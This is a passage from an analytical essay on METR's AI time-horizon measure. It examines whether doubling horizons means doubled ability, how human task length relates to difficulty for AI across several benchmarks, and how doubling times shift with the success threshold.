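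Zhao proved that any METR-style curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, as could any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less. In a model where tasks differ only in how risky they are, the fitted κ is a lower limit on the Weibull shape parameter within a task, so a fitted κ of 0.6 is compatible with falling, constant or rising risk during the task.

If an agent's repeated attempts at each task nearly always have the same outcome, tasks of the same length must differ a lot in difficulty, which can account for much of the curve's flatness. Zhao used this agreement between attempts to estimate how risk changes during a task. For the strongest models, the 95% intervals indicated rising risk in all five cases on TH1.0 and in nine of ten on TH1.1. When Zhao kept only tasks whose human times came from baseliners, the counts dropped to three of five and none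 of ten, so the evidence for rising risk is fragile.

These estimates describe what happens within a task only if the first part of a long task is as easy as it would be if the task ended there. Ord's account of the two-day task relies on the same assumption, since Monday's work must carry the same risk whether or not Tuesday's follows. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48 steps. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain continued to 96 than when it ended at 48.

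The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on the first model and about half on the second. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short chain. On these chains, joining two pieces of work makes each piece harder, so their separate risks don't add up to the risk of the whole. Zhao tested two small open models on one artificial task. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths, so we can't tell from them whether software work behaves the same way.

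### What a doubling does to the odds

The best argument that a doubling has a constant meaning comes from the shape of METR's curve and doesn't require tasks to add up. On that curve, an agent with horizon h has odds of success (h/t)^β on tasks of length t, where β is the slope. If all agents share one slope, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds by 2^β at every task length, whatever the starting horizon. With a slope of 0.7, the factor is about 1.6. An agent that succeeds on 20% of tasks of a certain length would rise to 29%, one at 50% to 62%, and one at 90% to 94%.

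In this sense, increasing the horizon from one hour to two is the same improvement as increasing it from ten hours to 20, so equal ratios represent equal improvements, as a log-interval scale requires. This applies to average success at each task length, and an agent's chances on a particular task may change by more or less.

The argument fails if agents have different slopes. Suppose agent A has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6, while agent B has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. On one-minute tasks, A succeeds about 92% of the time and B more than 99%. On 16-hour tasks, A succeeds 16% of the time and B only 11%, even though B's horizon is twice as long. However, METR found that a single slope for all agents predicted unseen results better than separate slopes, which supports assuming a shared slope.

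Even then, with a slope of 0.7, the horizon has to grow 2.7-fold to double the odds of success. If "twice as able" means having twice the odds of success on tasks of any given length, ability is proportional to h^0.7, where h is the horizon. A seven-month doubling time for the horizon then becomes ten months for ability, and the recent doubling time of 3.6 months becomes about five.

The odds can determine the missing power k only if we choose to measure ability by odds. The logarithm of the odds would be an equally reasonable measure. On that scale, each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount, about 0.49, and there is no constant doubling time.

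### A precedent in reading tests

Nguyen and Fithian point to the Lexile Framework for reading as an earlier attempt to tie an ability estimate to something outside the test. It grades texts mainly by sentence length and word rarity. A reader's score is the text level at which they should understand about three quarters of the material. Teachers can use the score to choose books, much as people can use a time horizon to picture the tasks an agent might complete.

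Nguyen and Fithian call this approach capability anchoring. It makes scores easier to understand, but it doesn't make their ratios meaningful. Lexile scores can fall below zero, so a reader with a score of 1,000 is not twice as good as one with 500. Time horizons are always positive and come in a familiar unit, so it is much easier to mistake a doubled horizon for doubled ability.

Their own results show how little the choice of minutes adds to the measurement of ability. They estimated each AI's ability on an abstract scale and compared it with METR's horizons, using the formula

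minutes = 2^(u + v·ability)

Here u sets a multiplier and v sets a power. Nguyen and Fithian chose both to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, and the fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.996). This is good evidence that the logarithm of METR's horizon tracks ability on these tasks, but not that ability doubles when the horizon does, because another value of v would describe the same abilities with a different doubling time.

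### From horizons to useful work

An employer may care about how much work an agent can take over, rather than about odds or risk per minute. If a job has equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks, and the slope is again 0.7, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of the tasks and one with a two-hour horizon would complete 60%. If the tasks are weighted by the hours they take people, the completed share would rise from 34% to 45%. Doubling the horizon would therefore increase the completed work by a fifth when measured in tasks and by about a third when measured in human hours.

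This fits Kwa's point in METR's note that doubling the horizon doesn't double automation. The sums above also leave out the extra labour of fixing the remaining failures. Kwa says that to estimate a research team's speedup from horizons, one would have to measure how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. These times would depend on both task length and the agent's horizon. Kwa suggests collecting them from screen recordings or coding tool logs.

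Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data OpenAI and Google have released on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted scores on a general index of AI benchmarks into METR's units instead of using METR's own measurements, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

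If the gap stayed the same, it would act like a change of unit, and METR's doubling time would apply to the companies' work too. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted, so a doubling time from METR's tasks would have overstated how fast AI was taking on longer work at OpenAI in that period. This evidence covers only four months at one company.

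## Are tasks that take people longer also harder for AI?

Whether each doubling of the time horizon is an equal increase in ability depends on how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes people. Three claims about this relation are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim is that longer tasks are harder on average, which makes the relation *monotone*. A horizon requires at least this, because otherwise an agent's success rate could cross 50% at several different task lengths. A stronger claim is that the relation is *log-linear*, so that going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from ten hours to 20. The strongest claim is that human time is *predictive*, meaning it accounts for most of the differences in difficulty between individual tasks. Even if the relation were log-linear on average, tasks of the same length could differ enormously in difficulty. The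 horizon would then be a poor guide to any particular task, even though it summarized the average well.

### Length and success in METR's data

Kwa and colleagues compared their models' average success rate on each task with the logarithm of the time the task takes people. This measure of length accounted for about four fifths of the variation in average success (R² ≈ 0.8).

This relation is strong largely because the suite's tasks range in length from about one second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings. If the suite covered only half as many doublings, but tasks of equal length still differed just as much from each other, R² would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. With a quarter as many, it would be 0.2.

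The format of the tasks also changes with their length. The short SWAA tasks are single questions, and the original GPT-4 got 98% of them right. The longer HCAST tasks require an agent to work with files and tools, and GPT-4 completed 23% of those. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between the two groups, and some of it may be due to format rather than length.

Tasks of similar length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. For example, METR found that GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of tasks near its horizon, and always succeeded or always failed on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six attempts would all have the same outcome on only 3% of them. Across all AIs and tasks in TH1.1, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas a METR-style curve with independent attempts implies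 about 60%.

Some tasks also tend to be harder for AI models in general than expected from their length. Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success rate on each task was above or below the rate predicted from the task's length. The average correlation of these differences between models was 0.38, compared with about 0.7 for the raw success rates.

Two small jobs from METR's own code repository show that tasks can take people similar amounts of time but differ in difficulty for AI. Each took the people who maintain the code about five minutes, and contractors who didn't know it took 81 and 93 minutes. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, averaged 0.875 out of 1 on the first job, repairing a plotting step that stopped with a missing-file error, but scored zero on the second, writing simple comments in ten files.

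### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues suspected that some tasks were hard for AI because they were "messy". They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 properties, such as whether the agent can't easily check its answer, has to ration a limited resource, or works in an environment that changes by itself. The average task had 3.2 of these properties and none had more than eight. Writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

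At a given length, each additional messiness property reduced success on HCAST tasks by about 8%. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function when each test of it was costly.

Longer tasks in the suite also tend to be messier, so some of the drop in success along METR's curve may be due to messiness rather than length. On a suite where long tasks were no messier than short ones, success would probably fall more slowly with length. But the estimated effect of messiness may also be too large, because the researchers chose properties they expected current models to struggle with.

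Messiness lowered agents' success rates but did not noticeably slow their progress. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner group.

Making a task longer for people can make it easier for AI. In one HCAST task, the agent has to find a fact in a folder of documents. METR made a harder version by giving the files and folders meaningless names and removing the hint about which report contained the answer. People's time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without the hint, it searched more widely. One pair of tasks can't overturn an average across 170 tasks, but it shows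 why the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI needs evidence.

### A conversion function for human time

METR's curve assumes that the relation between human time and difficulty is a straight line on a log scale, so it can't reveal a bend. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa recommended that anyone with a large enough benchmark use a monotone spline, a curve that can bend but never reverses direction. METR later tried a separate spline for each agent, but these predicted unseen results no better than straight lines with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted one spline to the results of all 26 AIs together.

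They call this spline the conversion function, f, because it converts human time into expected AI difficulty. In the simpler of their two models,

log-odds of success = α − β·f(log₂ t)

where t is the task's human time, α depends on the AI's ability, and β is a slope that all AIs share. METR's shared-slope curve is the special case in which f is a straight line.

Their second model uses item response theory to give each task a difficulty of its own:

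difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + individual effect

The family effect is the difficulty that similar tasks share beyond what their length predicts, and the individual effect is whatever remains. Both average zero across tasks, and the model estimates how widely they vary at each length. It also allows an AI's repeated attempts at a task to agree more often than independent attempts would, so ten attempts at one task carry less weight than one attempt at each of ten tasks. Nguyen and Fithian obtain a success curve by averaging the predicted success rate over the spread of difficulties at each length.

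They tested the models by cross-validation. They divided the suite's 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group using models fitted to the other four. Each family stayed in one group, so a model couldn't be fitted to one crossword task and then tested on another. They scored the predictions in four ways, two of which directly graded the horizons at or near 50% and 80% success. With three ways of weighting the tasks, this gave 12 scores, and both new models did better than the straight-line model on all of them.

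The improvement came mostly from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For most individual AIs, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest AIs, all three models gave nearly the same success curves.

The fitted conversion function is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of human time adds only 0.2 units of difficulty in this range and one unit elsewhere, and that β is 0.485. (On a straight line, this β is equivalent to a slope of 0.7 in METR's formula, which uses natural logarithms of time.) An AI with a three-minute horizon would then complete 42% of 30-minute tasks, compared with 17% under a straight line. To raise its horizon to 30 minutes, it would need to multiply its odds of success by only 1.4, whereas going from 30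 minutes to five hours would require multiplying them by five.

In the flat range, a small error in an AI's estimated ability also causes a large error in its horizon. For some AIs, the corrected horizons are outside METR's original 95% intervals.

The flat range might partly reflect how people spent their time. METR staff watched recordings of baseliners and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, they often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If that time varies between tasks, it can make some of them longer without making them harder for AI.

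Nguyen and Fithian's analysis can't test whether difficulty ever falls as tasks get longer, because their spline assumes it doesn't. If 20-minute tasks were slightly easier for AI than five-minute tasks, the fitted curve would still be flat. Their results are therefore evidence against a log-linear relation between two and 30 minutes, but they don't show whether difficulty falls anywhere in that range.

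### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian propose two tests of whether a higher horizon represents a meaningful gain in capability. One, predictiveness, is whether the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. In an invented example, an AI with a three-minute horizon completes 50% of three-minute tasks, while an AI with a 30-minute horizon, ten times as long, completes only 58%.

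To test this, they plot difficulty against the logarithm of human time, with both measured in standard deviations, and check whether the conversion function is steeper than a line of slope 0.71. At that slope, length and all other factors combined contribute equally to the differences in difficulty, so a steeper function means that length contributes more. For METR's tasks, the function is steeper than this line over the full range, but not between two and 30 minutes.

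Comparability means that equal ratios of horizons have the same meaning throughout the range. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian plot each AI's predicted success on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the AI's release date. Each length is about four times the one before, so if each fourfold increase adds the same difficulty, the seven lines should be evenly spaced on a log-odds scale. The lines for four and 15 minutes are much closer together than other neighboring lines. METR's straight-line model can't reveal this unevenness because it would space the lines evenly whatever the results.

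Passing both tests wouldn't be enough to validate the horizon, because Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work, that one number can describe a task's difficulty for every AI, and that human time means the same thing across tasks.

### Do METR's figures measure minutes or ability?

The ability estimates of Nguyen and Fithian, once rescaled into minutes, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. Their corrected horizons match less closely.

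The explanation is that METR fits its curves to an AI's results on every task in the suite, and only some of those tasks are in the flat range. The overall estimate of ability is therefore still good. METR then converts this ability into minutes using a straight line that does not account for the flat range.

Between two and 30 minutes, METR's published time horizons measure AI ability better than they measure task length. Equal ratios between them represent roughly equal steps in ability, so they come close to a log-interval scale. But the AI's success rate actually crosses 50% at a different task length. The warning that going from three to 30 minutes is an easy improvement applies to corrected horizons, which give that length. METR's own figures largely avoid this distortion because they follow ability.

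The published doubling time is thus closer to the time AI takes to improve in ability by a fixed amount, which corresponds to a doubling of task length on average across the suite. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that METR's figures have grown exponentially. They fitted all their models without using release dates, so the trend doesn't come from their assumptions about growth.

### Longer mathematics problems

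A similar relation appears in mathematics. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, studied 50 problems from a website where people combine mathematics and programming to find a numerical answer. The data included 3,840 attempts by 26 AI configurations, some of which used the same model with different settings or tools. They measured human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest solution times on the site, so it represents very strong solvers.

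For each of 22 configurations, Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems into six groups by human time and fitted the exponential curve used in Ord's constant-hazard model to the groups' average success rates. The median R² was 0.92, which is good evidence that longer problems are harder on average. But this R² overstates how well human time predicts success on a single problem, because averaging hides differences within each group. Holmes and Schmitt also had to leave out groups in which an AI solved nothing.

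The results can't show whether the relation between task length and difficulty is log-linear. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the exponential curve gives a 50% horizon of 4.07 hours and METR's curve gives 4.28, even though the two curves make different assumptions about how difficulty rises with length.

The number of tokens, or pieces of text, that an AI generates for each correct answer offers another view of difficulty. Holmes and Schmitt fitted the formula

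tokens = a·(human time)^b

b was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations that could be fitted, meaning that cost grew more slowly than human time. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested the opposite, that machine effort would grow faster than human effort as problems got harder. For GPT-5.4, b was 0.64, so a problem that takes people twice as long requires about 56% more tokens. R² was 0.54, so human time accounted for about half the variation in the logarithm of the cost between problems.

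This comparison includes only problems that the AI solved in at least half its attempts, so it leaves out the problems that were hardest for the AI. Holmes and Schmitt suggest that AI may also have an advantage on longer problems because it writes code quickly, while people spend much of their time programming.

### Prices, videos and exam questions

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined several benchmarks on which task length, or a proxy for it, was a poor guide to difficulty. One was SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of freelance programming jobs and the prices clients paid for them. o1's success was not significantly related to a job's price. METR found this surprising because the jobs seem similar to tasks on which length does matter, and Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he still didn't know the reason. Prices may be a poor measure of working time, or working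 time may be a poor measure of difficulty on these jobs, but the prices alone aren't enough to tell which.

The relation was also weak for questions about videos. On the Video-MME benchmark, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extended this trend and estimated that Gemini's success rate would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Longer videos weren't always harder, since models usually scored lower on LongVideoBench for videos of eight to 15 seconds than for videos of 15 to 60 seconds.

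Long videos might contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR tested whether the amount of relevant footage affects success. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is needed to answer the question. Doubling the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero.

These results show that video length is a bad substitute for human time, but they are weaker evidence about whether human time predicts difficulty for AI. A person can skip through an hour-long video and answer a question in much less than an hour. METR also suspects that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning, since the questions stay about the same length.

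On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, those that took people longer seemed harder for the weaker GPT-4 Turbo, but not much harder for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR did not see the relation weaken like this on its own suite, and it could not rule out that mistakes in the GPQA answer key caused the weakening there. If strong models fail mainly on faulty questions, their errors may have little to do with how long a question takes people.

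METR decided not to report horizons for a benchmark if doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half the models. On METR's own suite, the factor averaged about 1.8.

### Thousands of workplace tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, found a much weaker relation. The researchers started from a US government database of what people do in their jobs and used AI to write realistic examples of more than 6,000 tasks. They gave these to 41 language models and collected over 60,000 ratings of the answers from workers with experience in the relevant occupation. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. The workers also estimated how long each task would take a person.

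The average success rate was 60%, and a tenfold increase in task length reduced it by only about 6.6 percentage points. On the curve for all models together, success falls from about 73% on one-minute tasks to 57% on eight-hour tasks. That curve puts the 50% horizon at about 100 hours and the 80% horizon at less than three seconds, so neither number usefully summarizes what the models can do.

AI success fell significantly with task length in only 11 of 22 occupational groups. In the others, including law and healthcare, the trend was indistinguishable from zero. Some of those groups had few ratings, but healthcare practitioners had more than 5,000. Computer and mathematical occupations showed a significant decline, but it was barely steeper than the average.

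One way to compare these results with METR's is to calculate how much the odds of failure rise when task length doubles.

| Tasks | Odds of failure multiply by |
|---|---|
| Project Euler, three strongest AIs | 2.3 to 4.1 |
| METR's suite, average agent | 1.8 |
| METR's minimum for reporting horizons | 1.28 |
| Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 1.15 |
| Workplace tasks in personal care, the steepest group | 1.12 |
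| Workplace tasks in computing and mathematics | 1.09 |
| All workplace tasks | 1.08 |

The Project Euler figures follow from the ratios of 80% to 50% horizons, and the video figure is based on assumed typical lengths of 1 minute and of 42 minutes.

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference. When they refitted METR's data using their own method, METR's curve was four times as steep as theirs. Excluding METR's shortest tasks hardly changed this. Errors in the workers' time estimates would tend to flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Fitting each AI model separately didn't generally produce steeper curves.

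Their preferred explanation is that METR's tasks mostly have definite answers, while many workplace tasks can have several acceptable ones. They also offer a model in which success depends on the number of steps that build on each other, since a serious mistake in any of them can ruin the result. In this model, success falls quickly with task length if longer tasks have many more of these steps, but slowly if the extra time goes into work that doesn't depend on earlier steps. METR's explanation for the video results is similar. But the slope alone can't confirm this, because large unexplained differences between tasks would also flatten the curve.

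The survey's format may also have contributed. Each prompt had to fit all the necessary information into about 150 words, and the models could answer in at most 700. If people normally spend much of a long task gathering information, the AI could skip that part because the prompt supplied it. The study is therefore good evidence that how long a task takes people predicts little about the quality of short written answers, but weaker evidence about agents that have to carry out a long job from start to finish.

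A flat curve can also make a doubling time misleadingly short. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of tasks that leading models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while the models' success rates rose by eight to ten percentage points a year. With a curve as steep as the one they fitted to METR's data, the same yearly improvement in the odds of success would give a doubling time of almost 11 months. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

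### Comparing different kinds of work

Even if longer tasks are harder for AI within one kind of work, a task that takes people longer can be easier for AI than a shorter task of another kind. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* points out that leading AI systems in 2025 completed a little over 40% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs, although the median task took people about two minutes. The same systems could quickly find information in texts that would take people days to read. METR excludes such searches because it doesn't count divisible work as one long task. This removes some of the obvious exceptions, but it also means that a task's length on METR's scale doesn't depend only on how long it takes people.

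The successor benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), found that computer-use tasks that take people longer were more often hard for agents. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76% were hard, compared with 57% of those between 30 minutes and two hours. But 44% of the tasks under 30 minutes were hard too, because agents struggled to see the screen and interact with it. Knowing that a task was short was therefore little help in predicting whether it would be easy for an agent.

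*The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions more generally whether a common unit of time can compare tasks that are difficult in such different ways as discovering a law of physics, factoring a huge number and persuading a head of state to end a war. This is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of general ability. The objection is weaker for METR's suite, where the tasks are more alike and most have measured human times.

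### How strong is the case for software?

Across the whole range of METR's tasks, there is a strong relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian also conclude this, even though they found that the relation is flat between two and 30 minutes. That stretch covers about four of the range's nearly 17 doublings, and METR's long-run trend also spans most of the others, so the flat stretch has little effect on the trend.

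It matters more when comparing two models whose horizons differ by a few doublings, especially if one horizon is in the flat range. The overall relation between length and difficulty also can't show that length is a good guide to difficulty among the longest tasks, which now distinguish leading models. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that leading models' horizons were passing through in 2025. TH1.1 is larger, but 29% of its human times are expert values because METR had no usable timings.

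The evidence is also specific to METR's kind of software task. Success had little to do with the available measure of task length in SWE-Lancer, which consists of programming jobs, or in the workplace survey, which included computing occupations. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, and most have times from people who did the work. Any of these differences could explain the stronger relation between length and success on METR's tasks, and no study has varied them one at a time.

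## Does the doubling time survive a change of success threshold?

How steeply success falls as tasks get longer also determines whether the doubling time depends on the success threshold. By METR's threshold formula, an agent's 80% horizon is 2/β doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, where β is the slope of that fall. With a slope of 0.8, for example, the gap is 2.5 doublings. If later agents have the same slope, the gap stays constant, so the two trends are parallel on a log scale and have the same doubling time. The same is true for every other threshold.

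Different success thresholds give different doubling times if the slope changes over time. Suppose the 50% horizon grows from two hours to 16 in a year, which is three doublings, while the slope β falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widens from 2.5 doublings to 3.3, so the 80% horizon grows by only 2.2 doublings. The 99% horizon is 6.6/β doublings below the 50% horizon, so the flatter slope cancels almost all of its growth.

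| Threshold | Horizon at the start (slope 0.8) | Horizon a year later (slope 0.6) | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 16 hours | 8-fold | 4 months |
| 80% | 21 minutes | 95 minutes | 4.5-fold | 5.5 months |
| 99% | 23 seconds | 27 seconds | 1.2-fold | about 4 years |

If the slope then stayed at 0.6, all three horizons would again double every four months. If the slope steepened instead, the 80% horizon would grow faster than the 50% horizon.

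### The published horizons at 50% and 80%

METR describes the two trends as "very similar". That description fits its older results well, but the gap between the two horizons was much wider for the strongest model of early 2026.

| Agent | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | TH1.0 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | TH1.0 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
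| o3 (April 2025) | TH1.0 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | TH1.0 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | TH1.1 | 3.5 minutes | 37 seconds | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | TH1.1 | 5.3 hours | 42 minutes | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | TH1.1 | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 13.8 |

From GPT-3 to GPT-5 on TH1.0, the 50% horizon doubled every 6.4 months and the 80% horizon every 6.6 months. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 on TH1.1, the doubling times were 4.4 and 5.2 months, so on this newer suite the 80% horizon grew noticeably more slowly than the 50% horizon. Both comparisons are rough because each uses only two models, and all these figures predate METR's March 2026 correction to its fitting program.

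The difference also affects how clearly progress has sped up. At 50%, horizons seem to have started growing faster during 2024. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the 80% chart as also exponential, but "more ambiguous" about this speed-up. A falling slope would produce that pattern. It would mean that agents had improved faster on long tasks they sometimes complete than on short ones they nearly always complete.

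The wide gap for Claude Opus 4.6 is weak evidence of such a change, though. The model's 50% horizon is very uncertain, and METR's method alone can produce a wide gap.

### Why the 80% horizon is not a second measurement

METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't match the results at its top and bottom separately.

In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa explains that an agent's 80% horizon can fall without the agent getting worse at any task. If the agent improves at tasks that it completes only 20% of the time, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon. Kwa calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" that METR added as a check on robustness. Agreement between the 50% and 80% trends is a weaker check than it seems, because each agent's two horizons come from the same fitted curve.

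Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks that take people under 15 minutes as successes. Its 50% horizon fell, but its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and the curve's slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. These few failures therefore account for much of the gap between the model's original 80% horizon of about one hour and its 50% horizon of about 12 hours.

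### The correction and the alternative curves

The penalty on steep slopes, which METR removed in March 2026, had flattened the curves further. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 14.5 hours to 12. Barry's figures imply that its 80% horizon rose from 63 minutes to about 70, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon fell from 13.8 to about 10. 80% horizons generally rose, and those of earlier models changed the most, so measured growth slowed at 80% as well as at 50%.

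Barry then tried other curves. One gives all agents the same slope. Another caps success at 99.5%, because people also fail about one trivial task in 100 or 200. A third is the Weibull curve, which Ord adopted. The next table compares them for Claude Opus 4.6. The 80% figures and all but the first 50% figure come from undoing the noise adjustments in Barry's results. The 99% figures come from extending each curve.

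| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected curve | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Common slope for all agents | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Weibull | 11 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 8 seconds |

Other models' horizons generally varied less from curve to curve. The choice of curve matters most for the newest and strongest models. These are at the end of the trend line, so the choice can affect the recent doubling time as well as individual horizons.

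When Barry tested the curves on task families left out of the fit, the common slope had the lowest error on both measures. Barry had started by pulling the agents' slopes partway towards their average, and predictions kept improving the more strongly the slopes were pulled, until they were all the same. In Nguyen and Fithian's tests, the common slope also beat separate slopes, on 11 of 12 scores.

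With a common slope, the 50% and 80% doubling times are equal by construction, so a chart that assumes one can't test whether they agree. The common-slope model's better predictions show that METR has too few tasks to estimate each agent's slope accurately, and that estimating the slopes separately adds more error than treating them as equal. They don't prove that all agents have the same slope, and a slow decline in the slope could still be real. But the apparent decline from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 is too small, given the noise, to establish that the 80% horizon is growing more slowly than the 50% horizon.

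### A typical task or a random one?

An 80% horizon can mean different things even when the data are agreed. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes the success rate on a *typical* task, one of average difficulty for its length, from the *marginal* success rate, which is the rate on a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length.

An invented example shows why they differ. An agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, so its odds of completing a 30-minute task of average difficulty are 4 to 1, or 80%. Now suppose half of all tasks are as hard for the agent as average tasks eight times as long, and the other half are as easy as average tasks one-eighth as long. The agent then completes 33% of the hard 30-minute tasks and 97% of the easy ones, or 65% overall. The overall rate is below 80% because 80% is already high, so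 the easy tasks raise it less than the hard tasks lower it. The agent's success rate on randomly drawn tasks reaches 80% only when the tasks are under ten minutes long. At two hours the gains and losses cancel, so the 50% horizon is the same in both senses.

Moss fitted a model that gives each of METR's tasks its own difficulty, and found that the 80% horizon for a typical task was roughly ten or more times longer than the marginal 80% horizon, which applies to a random task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. For GPT-5.2, the best model in the analysis, the marginal horizon was about six minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons described typical tasks and were about ten times too long for predicting how an agent will do on a random task.

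Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length flattens the curve. METR never calculates an average difficulty that could define a typical task. Barry agreed. Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's figures typical, but still doubted that they were marginal, since METR doesn't explicitly average over the differences between tasks.

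Barry had built a similar model and calculated marginal 80% horizons, but for recent leading models they were about twice as long as METR's, not ten times shorter. Barry's best guess was that the difference came from tasks whose human times were estimated by experts rather than measured. These estimates can be far off, and Moss's model treats the errors as real differences in difficulty. Tasks of equal length then seem to vary more in difficulty than they do, which shortens the marginal horizon. Barry calculated horizons using only tasks with measured times.

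Nguyen and Fithian's later analysis also counts against a tenfold error, at least for the strongest AIs. Its horizons are marginal in Moss's sense, yet its success curves for those AIs nearly coincide with the simple curve with a common slope.

The dispute barely affects the doubling time. In Moss's model, the marginal 80% horizon is shorter than the typical one by a constant factor, so both double every 4.3 months if growth is exponential. The factor does delay the first one-month horizon at 80% success, from February 2029 to October 2030.

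### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

In the table, the 99% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 range from eight seconds to two minutes, although all four curves describe the same results. To estimate these horizons better, researchers would have to observe rare failures directly instead of extending a curve.

METR's January 2026 note puts the requirement at about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. On 30 independent tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 99% has a 74% chance of making no mistakes, but one with a rate of 95% still has a 21% chance. On 300 tasks, the first would fail about three and the second about 15, a clear difference. TH1.1 has 228 tasks for the whole range from one second to 30 hours. Repeating the same tasks more often wouldn't help much, because an agent's attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome. The tasks also have to be diverse enough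 to include the kinds of problem that the agent would fail on in actual use.

Faulty tasks also limit how high the success threshold can be set. If 2% of tasks reject correct answers, even a perfect agent scores 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon is zero. Measuring a 99% horizon therefore requires far fewer than 1% of tasks to be faulty, a standard that well-known coding benchmarks have not met. SWE-bench, for example, gives an agent a problem report from an open-source software project and runs hidden tests on the agent's repair. OpenAI found that some of these tests rejected correct repairs, and in 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 problems to produce a cleaner set, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later reported similar faults in that set. Programmers often write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different repair that works equally well.

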